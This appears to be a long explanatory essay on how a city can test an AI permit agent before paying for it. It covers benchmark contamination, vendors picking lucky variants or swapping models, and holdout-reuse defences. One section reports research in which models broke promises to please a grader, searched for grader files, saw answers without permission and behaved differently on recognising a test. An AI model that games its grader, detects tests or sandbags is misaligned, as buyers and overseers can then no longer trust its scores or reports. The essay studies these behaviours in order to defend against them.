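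OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4 percent had serious faults. Some hidden tests, for example, required a function with a particular name that the task never mentioned. But a newer model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had such a parameter.

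OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the task's wording for at least some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number.

This shows that the models remembered some of the test, but OpenAI does not estimate how much this raised their scores. The best scores had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and part of that may have been real progress. The faults probably made contamination more helpful, because an agent cannot work out an arbitrary name it hasn't been given, but it can remember one it saw in training. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination and no model could recite a complete fix.

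The city's invented applications are not in any model's training data at first, but they could enter it if the city publishes the suite in response to a public-records request, or if the vendor keeps the tasks from a pilot and trains on them. It is fine for an agent to have already read the permit rules on the city's website, because that prepares it better for the job as well as the test.

Newly written test items may not be new to the vendor. Singh and colleagues, many of whom work at Cohere, examined requests that Arena users had sent to Cohere's models and found that 7.3 percent of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Clerks who write a new suite every year could easily repeat themselves too.

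### Choosing the best of many variants

A vendor can also get a misleading score without any training. Before delivery, it usually has several candidate versions of the agent, with different instructions, settings or models. If the vendor knows the test, it can run every version and deliver the one that scores highest.

Suppose the vendor has 27 variants, each with a true success rate of 85 percent, and tries them on the 100-task version of the permit test. If the scores vary independently, each has a standard error of about 3.6 points. The highest of 27 such scores will typically be about two standard errors above the average, so

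85 + 2 × 3.6 ≈ 92 percent

Each variant has about a 10 percent chance of reaching the pass mark of 90, so the chance that at least one of the 27 reaches it is 1 − 0.9²⁷, or about 94 percent.

The winner will probably fall back towards 85 percent in the official test if it had a lucky run, but will score about 92 percent again if these particular 100 tasks happen to suit it.

Real variants also differ in quality, so choosing the highest scorer gives the vendor a somewhat better agent. If the variants' true rates average 85 percent with a standard deviation of three points, the winner will score about 94 percent but have a true rate of about 89, so its score overstates the improvement.

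Chatbot Arena let companies test model variants privately and published a score only for the model they released. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. To test how much a second attempt could raise a score, they submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

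LMArena correctly replies that the scores of the identical copies are within each other's margin of error, but a company allowed to choose between two results can still pick the one that scored higher by chance. The more serious dispute is about how much this raises scores. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena answers that the simulation's result depends on how much variation the researchers assumed, and itself estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical criticism of the simulation, also reports negligible differences among 50 identical variants.

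On the Arena's scale, a model with an 11-point lead over another should win about 52 percent of the votes between them, and one with a 100-point lead about 64 percent. LMArena's figure seems more plausible for identical models, since thousands of votes leave little room for luck, but it is a weaker guide to variants that differ. Both sides have an interest in the answer, because Cohere competes on the leaderboard that LMArena runs. The programmer Simon Willison objects that LMArena's defence misses the main problem, which is that companies can still try dozens of models and publish only the best result.

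LMArena also argues that the bias disappears as new users vote on the released model. The city would get no such correction if it ran the suite once, paid the vendor and stopped testing. The score would also depend much more on chance, because it would come from 100 or 200 tasks instead of thousands of votes.

### Testing one version and supplying another

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download and promoted its second-place ranking on Chatbot Arena. That ranking came from a different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena later tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

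Users became suspicious because the downloaded model did worse than its ranking suggested. LMArena then released more than 2,000 comparisons with the votes and full answers. The experimental version tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, and it dropped from second place to fifth when LMArena adjusted for style. The fall to 32nd exaggerates the difference in performance, since many models on the leaderboard had nearly the same score.

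Whether Meta broke a rule is debatable. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that LMArena did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. But Meta had not made clear that the score belonged to a different model from the one people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. Meta's head of generative AI denied a separate allegation that the company had trained on test sets. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times months later that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

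Substitution would be easier with the permit agent because the city never receives a copy of the model. The vendor could run the acceptance test on an expensive model and then switch to a cheaper one. Meta's customers could download the standard model and compare, but the city would see only that the agent had become worse, and might blame an unusual batch of applications.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

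Volkswagen sold cars that switched automatically between one mode for emissions tests and another for normal driving. In 2006 its engineers began designing a diesel engine for the US market, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides were about to take effect. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they concluded that they could not meet the limits and still build a car that enough people would buy, so they decided to cheat on the test.

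US regulators tested cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The test followed published sequences of speeds, which Volkswagen's software detected. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test, so the car met the limits, but cut them back on the road, where the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

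Around 2012 some cars developed hardware faults, and the engineers suspected that the test mode was straining the exhaust system. They made the software better at recognising tests so that cars would spend less time in that mode. The company told regulators and customers that the update would improve durability and emissions.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust while the cars drove on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned the study, which the university published in March 2014. California's air regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then tested cars themselves and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen employees blamed innocent technical problems. The EPA issued its formal notice of violation on 18 September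 2015, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in March 2017, and the court imposed a $2.8 billion penalty, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*. The company also agreed to pay $1.5 billion in civil settlements, separate from much larger settlements over the cars. One agreement required it to test cars in use with the same type of portable equipment that had revealed the cheating.

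This was fraud, because the company lied to regulators about what it was selling. The case is unusually clear, since the cars could meet the limits and did so whenever they were tested. More tests on the same rollers would have produced more good results. A larger permit suite would also fail to catch a vendor that treated the city's test account differently from its live account.

### Intel's compiler and the SPEC benchmark

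The benchmark organisation SPEC publishes programs that computer makers run to compare processors. The results depend partly on the compiler, the software that translates source code into processor instructions. In 2024, SPEC ruled on a case involving Intel, which makes both processors and a compiler. Nobody had lied about the measurements, but Intel's compiler contained a speed-up that worked unusually well on one SPEC program, which converts documents from one format to another.

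SPEC explains the ruling in a note it has since added to affected results, such as SPEC (2023). The compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to make a change with "narrow applicability". The program ran faster, but customers running other software could expect little benefit. The program is one of ten in the suite's integer test, and the overall score is their geometric mean. If one program ran 50 percent faster and the other nine stayed the same, the overall score would rise by about 4 percent.

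ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* found the note about the compiler optimisation on results from several computer makers. Its follow-up, *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example*, raised the count to more than 2,500, and Tom's Hardware put it at over 2,600. SPEC kept these results in its database for historical reference but announced that it would publish no more that used the optimisation.

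SPEC's publication rules require each result to name the compiler used, so once SPEC had ruled against the optimisation, it could go back and mark every result that relied on it. A buyer that receives only a score from a vendor, such as "92 percent", could not check whether the score relied on a prohibited optimisation.

SPEC's distinction between narrow and wide applicability also fits changes a vendor makes to pass the city's sample tasks. After failing a task on this point, the vendor might add an instruction to compare the name on every proof of address with the applicant's name. That instruction helps with thousands of applications that are not in the suite. An instruction to look for the phrase "I've just moved" would help with little besides the Alder Street task.

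### Gaming that the vendor did not intend

An agent can learn to exploit tests even if everyone at the vendor behaves honestly. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts at tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader cannot distinguish good work from work that only appears good by its criteria, so training reinforces both. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts an early example from a video game, in which a program that was supposed to learn to collect a coin learned to run to the right instead.

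Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied what they call reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. It is hard to detect because reward-seeking and well-behaved models act identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and memos, to make them believe opposite things. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a programming task.

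The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version was much more responsive to what it thought the grader wanted. The researchers also varied beliefs about harmless programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 programming tests, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference over those of users and OpenAI's leaders as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied by test. In a separate experiment, an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points before training that taught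 it to cheat on tests, and by 86 points afterwards.

The comparison shows that reinforcement learning can make a model more attentive to its grader without anyone intending it. That is worrying for acceptance tests, because developers use more and more of it. The percentages do not show how often a product on sale would break a promise, because the o3 versions had received no safety training and the researchers had planted false beliefs in them. Some of the documents may also have made honesty more prominent, since the early version broke fewer promises after reading either set than before.

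There is similar evidence from other models. Højmark and colleagues report that METR detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it evaluated before release, than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. They also cite an Anthropic report in which a Claude Mythos model obtained correct answers it had no permission to see. In earlier work from 2025, Schoen and colleagues found unfinished versions of o3 looking for the grader's files.

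Reading an agent's logs will reveal some of this behaviour, but probably not all of it. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled attempts, including cases where neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Awareness of a grader is not cheating, since a model might notice it is being graded and still do the work properly.

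Models also sometimes behave differently because they recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.5 saw a conflict between what the user and the grader wanted, concluded that this was a test, and sided with the user. They chose such examples by hand, so these do not show how common the behaviour is. But they took the risk seriously enough to plant beliefs through training instead of stating them in the instructions. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise a test, whereas a language model may pick up the clues on its own. In the city's suite, 200 applicants with invented names who all apply on 20 March would be a fairly obvious clue.

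For most permit applications, the grader rewards what the city needs, a correct permit, so a reward-seeking agent would handle them well. Problems arise where the grader checks less than the city needs. For example, the Alder Street grader does not check whether the agent opened the vehicle registration. If every registration in the suite is in the applicant's own name, an agent could learn to skip the document and still pass. With real applications, it would then issue permits for cars registered to other people. A contract that only forbids dishonesty by the vendor would not cover this agent, because nobody at the vendor was dishonest.

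### How much overfitting to expect

The direct way to measure overfitting is to write a new test by the same method as the old one and compare the scores. If the scores match closely, there has been little overfitting, no matter how long people have known the old test.

Such comparisons are sometimes reassuring. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built new versions of two image-recognition tests that researchers had used for years. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percent on one of them, ImageNet, but models that had done better on the old test also did better on the new one. Recht's team concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that repeated use of the old tests had caused little of the drop. In 2024 a team at Scale AI wrote a new version of a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some families of language models did clearly worse on the new problems, but the leading models scored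 almost the same.

A buyer should therefore not assume that every high score on a known test is false. A drop on new tasks doesn't prove overfitting either, since the clerks may have written harder ones. But these studies tested models that classify pictures or answer short questions, and agents have more ways to satisfy a grader without doing the job. Moreover, the evidence of contamination in SWE-bench came from leading models.

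It is uncertain how far this applies to private acceptance tests, because buyers and vendors rarely publish their results. Some conditions should make overfitting less likely: the city's tasks are not on the web, no leaderboard encourages hundreds of companies to compete on them, and a vendor with 50 customers may not bother to tune its agent to one small suite. Overfitting should be more likely when the whole payment depends on a single score, or when the tasks run on the vendor's machines, where the vendor can see them.

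Fewer people can also check the results of a private test. University researchers could drive Volkswagen's cars on public roads, and anyone could download the standard Llama 4 model, but only the city and the vendor can compare the permit agent's test score with its work. The city can best do this while the agent runs beside the clerks, before it decides any real applications. If an agent that passed 92 percent of the test tasks gets only 80 percent of several hundred ordinary applications right, chance is unlikely to explain the gap, and the city should find out whether the vendor tuned the agent to the test, changed it afterward, or was given a test that was too easy.

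## Secret tests, fresh tests and limits on retesting

A vendor cannot tune its agent to tasks it has never seen. The city could therefore use a held-out test, giving the vendor the permit rules and 20 sample tasks but keeping the 200 scored tasks secret.

The argument for this secrecy depends on three claims, each only partly true: vendors adapt their agents to any check they know about, adapting raises the score more than it improves the agents' work, and hiding the tasks prevents vendors from adapting.

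Buyers often disclose their criteria because they want vendors to adapt to them. O'Reilly's *Establishing the Relative Importance of Evaluation Factors and Subfactors* explains that stating the criteria in a solicitation shows bidders what to emphasise and helps them decide whether to bid. The city, for example, wants vendors to read about the 60-day rule and build it into their agents.

Scores also don't always overstate performance. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) examined a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. About 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions and could see their score on 3,600 test items after each one. The final ranking used another 8,400 items. The visible scores differed from the final ones by no more than chance would explain. But the teams knew that only the hidden items would decide the prize, so they had a reason not to optimize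 for the visible score.

The claim that hiding the tasks prevents overfitting is the weakest of the three. A vendor can guess many of the tasks from the permit rules, and secrecy doesn't stop the vendor from supplying a different version of the agent after the test. The argument therefore gives the city a reason to hide the scored tasks for as long as possible, but not the rules behind them.

### Objections to secret standards

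If the contract requires only that the agent pass "the city's test", the vendor has to guess how much work that will take, and it will either charge for the risk or not bid. The city can avoid most of this problem by publishing everything except the tasks: the permit rules, the types of document, the share of each kind of application, the grading rules and the pass mark. The vendor doesn't need the details of individual test applications, such as an applicant's address.

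Faulty tasks are harder to deal with, because bidders would find many of the errors for free if they could read the tasks. The city can have the outside tester review the hidden tasks and let the vendor challenge individual failures after the test. But the vendor has to see a task to challenge it, so each correction made this way reveals a hidden task.

Public purchasing law also limits what a buyer can hide. When a US federal agency compares competing proposals, the solicitation must state every factor and significant subfactor that will affect the award, and their relative importance, but the agency does not have to disclose its rating method. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule, *2015.304 Evaluation factors*, requires the solicitation to state any numerical weights, though a "go/no go" factor may not have one. The Government Accountability Office, which hears protests from losing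 bidders, upholds them when an agency relied on a criterion that bidders could not have expected, but it lets agencies consider matters that follow logically from the stated criteria.

The hidden Alder Street task is probably fair if the solicitation names "accuracy in applying the permit rules" as a factor. A hidden set of applications in Portuguese would be unfair unless the solicitation mentioned other languages. State law governs the city's purchase, and many states have drawn on the American Bar Association's model procurement code, which bars buyers from evaluating bids on criteria missing from the invitation. In *TNS Dimarso* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that a public body must disclose its criteria and their weights. The body can keep its scoring method to itself, but it must normally fix that method before opening the bids.

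Those rules govern the choice of a vendor. Once it is signed, the contract determines what the vendor must deliver. The boards that decide US federal contract disputes generally let an agency use a reasonable test that the contract doesn't name, as long as the test doesn't impose a higher standard than the contract does. A buyer can therefore use hidden tasks to check whether the vendor delivered what it promised, but not to require more.

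A secret standard can also hide an arbitrary or political judgement. GSA's June draft would have allowed unannounced tests on undisclosed benchmarks. According to Kramarczyk and Robbins, GSA would have had to reveal the benchmarks only when it cited biased AI as grounds for acting against the contractor. BSA, a software trade association, asked for widely available evaluation methods instead of "undisclosed, bespoke government standards". The October clause dropped the list of Unbiased AI Principles, but Will reports that contractors must still supply, on request, documents and testing methods tied to those principles. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation wants requirements that contractors and the reasonably educated public can understand.

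The drawback of BSA's remedy is that widely available tests are the easiest for vendors to prepare for. A better safeguard is to ask whether a neutral expert who has read only the published rules could work out the answer to each hidden task. The Alder Street task would pass this check, but a task about "unsolicited ideological content" would fail because there is no published rule to apply.

### How testing uses up secrecy

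The city can keep its test tasks secret from the vendor only until it runs them. The permit agent runs on the vendor's servers, so every test application passes through them, and usually through the model supplier's servers too. If a test account submits two hundred applications in one afternoon, the vendor can easily find them in its logs. The city still holds the answer key, but a vendor employee with a copy of the permit rules could work out most of the answers by hand.

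The contract can forbid the vendor to keep the tasks or train on them. Federal agencies have such terms, and the October clause also defines "government usage context", which *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how it works. Logs of a secret test would seem to fit that definition. Such terms are difficult to enforce. The city could plant an invented detail in a few tasks, such as a street that doesn't exist, and later check whether the agent recognises it. Recognition would suggest that the vendor broke the terms, but the vendor may have kept the tasks even if the agent doesn't recognise the detail.

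Reported results also leak information. If the city reports only a pass or a failure, the vendor gets one of two possible messages. If it reports an exact score out of 200 tasks, there are 201 possible messages. If it lists the failed tasks, there are 2²⁰⁰, and the vendor learns exactly which tasks to work on.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how to calculate the damage. Suppose each version the vendor might submit has at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing undeservedly, which is the chance for an agent with a true success rate of 85 percent. After the city has reported some results, the chance that the next version passes undeservedly is at most

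2.5 percent × the number of different sequences of messages the vendor could have received

This is because the vendor can have a different version ready for each sequence, and each version has its own 2.5 percent chance.

If the city reports only passes and failures, and the vendor stops as soon as it passes, then before any new attempt the vendor knows only that every earlier attempt failed. Five attempts therefore carry a total risk of at most 5 × 2.5, or 12.5 percent. A single exact score has 201 possible values, and 201 × 2.5 is far above 100 percent, so the calculation no longer limits the risk. The risk would be much lower in practice, because no real vendor could exploit every possible score so perfectly. The calculation also ignores whatever the vendor learns from the tasks as they pass through its servers.

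Reporting so little hinders a vendor that honestly wants to repair its agent. The city could tell the vendor how many failures fell under each rule, such as six on expiry dates, and write a new sample task for each rule with several failures. The vendor would then know what to fix without learning which scored tasks its agent had failed.

### The reusable holdout

Software teams have a similar problem during development. They train a model on one set of data and check it on another, called the holdout, but each check influences the next version. Dwork and colleagues simulated how misleading this can become, using 20,000 records split evenly into training and holdout sets. Each record had 10,000 random measurements and a random yes-or-no label. A simulated analyst chose 500 measurements that seemed related to the label in both sets and combined them into one predictor. The predictor scored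 more than 63 percent on the holdout, but its true accuracy was 50 percent because the labels were random.

Their remedy, called Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout. For the permit agent it would work like this:

1. The vendor submits a version, and the program scores it on both the sample tasks and the hidden tasks.
2. The program compares the gap between the two scores with a threshold, such as four percentage points, after adding some random noise to the threshold.
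3. If the gap is smaller, the program reports the score on the sample tasks. The vendor could have calculated that itself, so it learns only that the two scores are close.
4. If the gap is larger, the program reports the hidden score with random noise added and takes one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

A vendor whose improvements carry over to new tasks can use Thresholdout for a long time because it rarely uses any of the budget, while a vendor that overfits uses it up quickly. With Thresholdout, the analyst in the experiment got an estimate within about four points of the true value. In a second experiment, where 20 of the measurements were related to the label, the analyst could still build a good predictor.

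Dwork and colleagues also prove a guarantee. To keep every reported score within τ of the true one, except with probability β, the number of hidden items must be of the order of

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min(B, √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ)))

where m is the number of submissions and B is the budget for overfitted ones. The first factor is roughly what the buyer would need if the vendor had fixed all its submissions in advance. The second is the price of letting it react to results. Because m appears only inside a logarithm, the vendor can make an enormous number of submissions, but the number of overfitted ones must stay below roughly the square of the number of items. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points to this limit and proposes an alternative that covers a wider class of hypotheses.

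The order of growth leaves out large constants. For 20 submissions, a tolerance of ten percentage points and 95 percent confidence, the proof requires more than a million hidden tasks, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment worked with far looser ones. But 200 tasks are too few for either the proof's settings or the experiment's. A score from 20 sample tasks has a typical error of about eight points, so a gap of more than four points would appear by chance more than half the time.

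### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a simpler method for contests, where the organiser needs an accurate figure only for the best submission so far. Their Ladder works as follows:

1. Score each new version on the hidden items.
2. If it beats the best published score by more than a set margin, publish the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

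The margin matters because a contestant can learn a lot from tiny changes in a score. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that needs no knowledge of the task. The contestant submits random sets of yes-or-no answers, keeps every set that scores above 50 percent, and then submits the majority answer from those sets for each item. Suppose each of the city's 200 tasks were only a choice between approving and refusing an application, and the city published exact scores. The combined answers would typically score about 65 percent after 100 random submissions and about 79 percent after 400, but they would still be right only half the time on new applications.

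A real vendor would start with a working agent, say one that passes 170 of the 200 tasks. Suppose the vendor tries 20 changes to the agent's instructions, one after another, and none of them makes the agent better in general. Each affects four tasks, with an even chance of turning each one into a pass or a failure. If the vendor keeps only the changes that raise the score, each change adds 0.75 passes on average, and the 20 together add 15. The agent now passes 185 tasks and meets the acceptance criterion, although its true success rate is still 85 percent.

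With a Ladder margin of five tasks, the vendor could not have done this by testing each change separately against the original agent. No single change can add more than four passes, so the city would have published the same score every time. The vendor could still combine changes blindly and hope to get lucky.

If k is the number of submissions and n the number of items, the worst error of each method grows as follows:

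| Method | Growth of the worst error |
|---|---|
| Publishing every score almost exactly | √(k/n) |
| The Ladder | ∛(log k / n) |
| The best any method could achieve | √(log k / n) |

The Ladder handles many submissions well because k appears only inside a logarithm, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles that term. But halving the error takes eight times as many items. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, found a randomised version that needs a little under six times as many. A contestant with several accounts can also get around some of the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items must grow in proportion to the number of accounts, which would be a problem if a vendor also submitted its agent through resellers.

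The city again has far too few items for the guarantee. With 20 submissions and a margin of five points, the proof requires about 33,000 items to keep the published score within ten points of the true score at 95 percent confidence, which is more than the number of applications the city receives in a year. This bound covers the worst case, and the method did much better in Blum and Hardt's own tests. A version that sets the margin automatically showed only a small bias under their attack with 4,000 items, and it produced almost the same rankings as the original contest on the Kaggle data.

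The Ladder also assumes that contestants cannot look up the answers. Kaggle contestants usually can't do this, even though they have the questions, but the permit vendor can find the answers in the rules. Neither method therefore suits a 200-task acceptance test on a hosted agent. The lesson for the city is to report as little as it can, allow few retests, and use new tasks for each one.

### Publishing the rules and committing to the tasks

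If the city publishes its rules but hides its tasks, the vendor has to trust that officials won't replace easy tasks with hard ones when the budget runs short. A cryptographic commitment removes the need for that trust. It uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one letter in the file produces a completely different string, and with a secure hash function, nobody can feasibly create two files with the same string or recover a file from its string.

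The city would proceed in this order:

1. The clerks finish the 200 tasks, the answer key and the grading program.
2. The city adds a long random number to each task file. Without it, the vendor could guess a task, calculate its hash and see whether it matched.
3. The city calculates a hash for each file and gives the vendor the list before signing.
4. The outside tester runs the test with those files.
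5. If the vendor disputes a failure, the city gives that task and its random number to the neutral expert, who recalculates the hash and compares it with the list.

Separate hashes let the expert open the Alder Street task without exposing the other 199. The whole procedure takes a programmer a few hours. A city without a programmer could give the expert a sealed copy of the files at signing, which serves much the same purpose as long as both sides trust the expert.

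A commitment proves that the city didn't change the tasks after signing, but not that the tasks are fair or the answers are right. An official who wanted the agent to fail could commit to 200 unreasonable tasks. The expert therefore needs the power to strike out any task that doesn't follow from the published rules, and the vendor should see enough of each failed attempt to know whether to object. It would also help if the city committed to 400 tasks and drew 200 by lot after delivery, so that neither side knew in advance which would count.

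Published purchasing contracts that use such a commitment for an AI test are hard to find. The method is old and takes little effort, so the reason is probably that few buyers have yet made payment depend on hidden tasks.

### New tasks and later cases

The safest course is to replace a set of tasks once a vendor has run it. Having the clerks write and check another 200 tasks by hand costs another $30,000. Writing all 400 at once and splitting them at random costs the same and makes the two sets comparable. If the clerks wrote the second set later, nobody could tell whether a lower score meant that the agent was overfitted to the first set or that the new tasks were harder.

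A program can make new tasks more cheaply by filling templates with different streets, dates and vehicles. Writing 40 templates would take 120 hours, and checking 200 finished tasks at 15 minutes each would take another 50, for a total of $8,500 at $50 an hour. After that, each new set costs $2,500 to check. The agent can't memorise the answers, but the vendor can still learn the templates, and 200 closely related tasks may provide little more information than 40. Templates work well for checking whether an agent applies the 60-day rule to any date, but they don't test situations the clerks never thought of.

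Applications that residents submit after the vendor delivers the agent are fresh in a stronger sense. They cannot be in the training data, nobody at the city chose them to suit one side, and they contain the real mix of renewals and unusual requests. The city could collect 200 of them while the agent runs alongside the clerks. Two clerks would decide each case independently before seeing the agent's proposal. At 12 minutes per clerk per case, this would take 80 hours and cost $4,000.

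Such cases are less convenient as a condition of payment. Neither side knows in advance how difficult they will be, so a vendor might miss the pass mark because many students without leases applied in September. Rare and dangerous situations may not occur during the test. Real applications contain personal data, which the vendor would have to protect. The agent also cannot write to residents at this stage, so the test does not measure its ability to ask for missing information.

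### Unannounced checks and random inspection

A held-out test cannot detect a vendor that runs one model during the test and another afterwards. To catch this, the city has to check the live service without warning. It could submit invented applications through the public website, using names, addresses and payment cards it has set up, and then cancel the resulting permits. The applications would have to arrive at ordinary times and look like everyone else's, or the agent or the vendor might recognise them. A senior official and the city's lawyer should know about the checks so that they can explain them when clerks find permits for cars that do not exist.

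A small number of checks can reveal a large drop in the agent's success rate. Suppose the city submits 50 such applications and investigates if the agent handles fewer than 43 correctly. If the success rate has fallen from 92 to 80 percent, the city will notice about 81 percent of the time. If the rate is still 92 percent, the city will raise a false alarm about 4 percent of the time. The 50 checks cost $7,500, at $150 per application including the clean-up.

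The city may not need to run the tests every year. In *Clause for Concern*, Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues model a buyer who cannot see how much effort a vendor puts in but can pay for a second check of the result. One of their examples is a company that buys AI-written code and doesn't know whether the vendor used an expensive model or a cheap one. Compiling the code is a nearly free but crude check, and hiring a programmer to review it is a better one. The buyer chooses when to pay for the review and how much to pay the vendor after each possible finding.

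The same reasoning applies to the permit agent. Suppose the vendor would save $20,000 a year by switching to a cheaper model that handles 80 percent of applications correctly, and the contract lets the city withhold $50,000 after a failed check. Switching raises the vendor's chance of failing a check by about 77 percentage points, from 4 to 81 percent. If p is the probability that the city checks in a given year, switching doesn't pay when

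p × 0.77 × $50,000 ≥ $20,000

so p must be at least 52 percent. The city could draw lots each year and spend about $3,900 on average instead of $7,500. An honest vendor would still lose about $1,100 a year on average to false alarms and would include that in its price. A second check before any money is withheld would reduce this loss.

If the city could withhold $100,000, it would need to check only about one year in four. Garbuz and colleagues show that when the buyer can commit to a probability of checking, no contract is best, because the buyer can always check less often and attach more money to the result, until the contract consists of an enormous payment with almost no chance of happening. They propose two realistic restrictions, either of which ensures that a best contract exists. One is that the buyer never pays more after a check than it would have paid without one. The city's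 contract already satisfies this, and the contract price caps what the city can withhold. US courts also refuse to enforce damages that work as a penalty.

The other restriction is that the buyer cannot commit to any probability of checking. The threat of a check then works only if the vendor believes the city will carry it out, even though a check costs $7,500 and usually finds nothing when the vendor is honest. In the model, random checking is believable only if the buyer is equally willing to check or not. In practice, a permit office short of money will be tempted to skip the check, and the vendor knows it. The city can make its threat more believable by holding the draw in public and setting the money aside when it signs the contract.

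Random checks can save money, but in the model they can't motivate a supplier to do anything that checking every time couldn't. A buyer could inspect every time and ignore some of the results, with the same effect on the supplier. Randomness can therefore save at most the cost of the inspections, and in some purchases that isn't enough to make the deal worthwhile. Garbuz and colleagues give an example in which good work is worth 2 to the buyer and costs the supplier 1, but the only informative inspection also costs 1. Paying for both uses up the whole benefit, so the buyer gains nothing from a deal that would have been worthwhile if it could trust the supplier.

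The model assumes that the vendor compares costs and penalties accurately and cannot tell when the city is checking. The Gujarat audit experiment gives some support, but it tested random repeat readings together with other changes.

### Comparing the defences

The ratings below are judgements for a buyer of the city's size, based on the evidence and calculations above. "Exploiting the grader" includes cases where nobody at the vendor intended it.

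| Defence | Tuning to known tasks | Choosing a lucky variant | Supplying another version | Exploiting the grader | Buyer changing the standard | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tasks | Strong until first use | Strong until first use | None | Weak | Makes it easier | Very little |
| Pass-or-fail reports, few retests | Partial | Strong | None | Weak | None | Very little |
| Commitment to the tasks | None | None | None | None | Strong after signing | A few hours |
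| New tasks from templates | Partial | Strong | None | Weak | None | $8,500, then $2,500 a set |
| Later real cases | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial | $4,000 for 200 |
| Unannounced live checks | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial | None | $7,500 for 50 |

The three cheapest defences work well together. Hidden tasks make it easier for officials to change the standard, but a commitment largely prevents that. Short reports and few retests keep the hidden tasks useful for longer. A small buyer can afford all three defences. It should add the later real cases if it can spare 80 hours of clerks' time, because they also show whether the agent does as well on real applications as on invented ones.

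Unannounced checks are the only strong defence against a vendor that changes the agent after the test, but they are the hardest to organise. A city that can't set up fake residents and payment cards could have a clerk redo the decisions on 50 randomly chosen live applications each year. That would catch a general decline in quality and cost much less.

None of these defences is strong against an agent that has learned to satisfy the grader without doing the work, because the grading of hidden tasks has the same gaps as that of published ones. Real cases help somewhat, because clerks who decide them independently will notice a wrong permit. Apart from using real cases, the city has to improve the grader and read a sample of the logs.

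## Writing the acceptance clause and testing again after changes

The city can use these defences only if the vendor agrees to them before signing, and vendors usually start from terms that promise much less. EM Law (2026) lists common disclaimers: the supplier does not guarantee that its AI is error-free or suits the customer's needs, and the customer alone must check the output. Sprintlaw's *Risk allocation in customer contracts for UK AI automation agencies* explains the vendor's concern that a supplier that promises a fixed level of accuracy or savings may end up as the customer's insurer.

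Shelkey (2026), in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, reports that more deals now include performance benchmarks, accuracy thresholds and a duty to fix poor results. Shelkey leads the technology contracts practice at the law firm Morgan Lewis but gives no figures, so it is unclear how common these terms have become.

### What technology lawyers recommend

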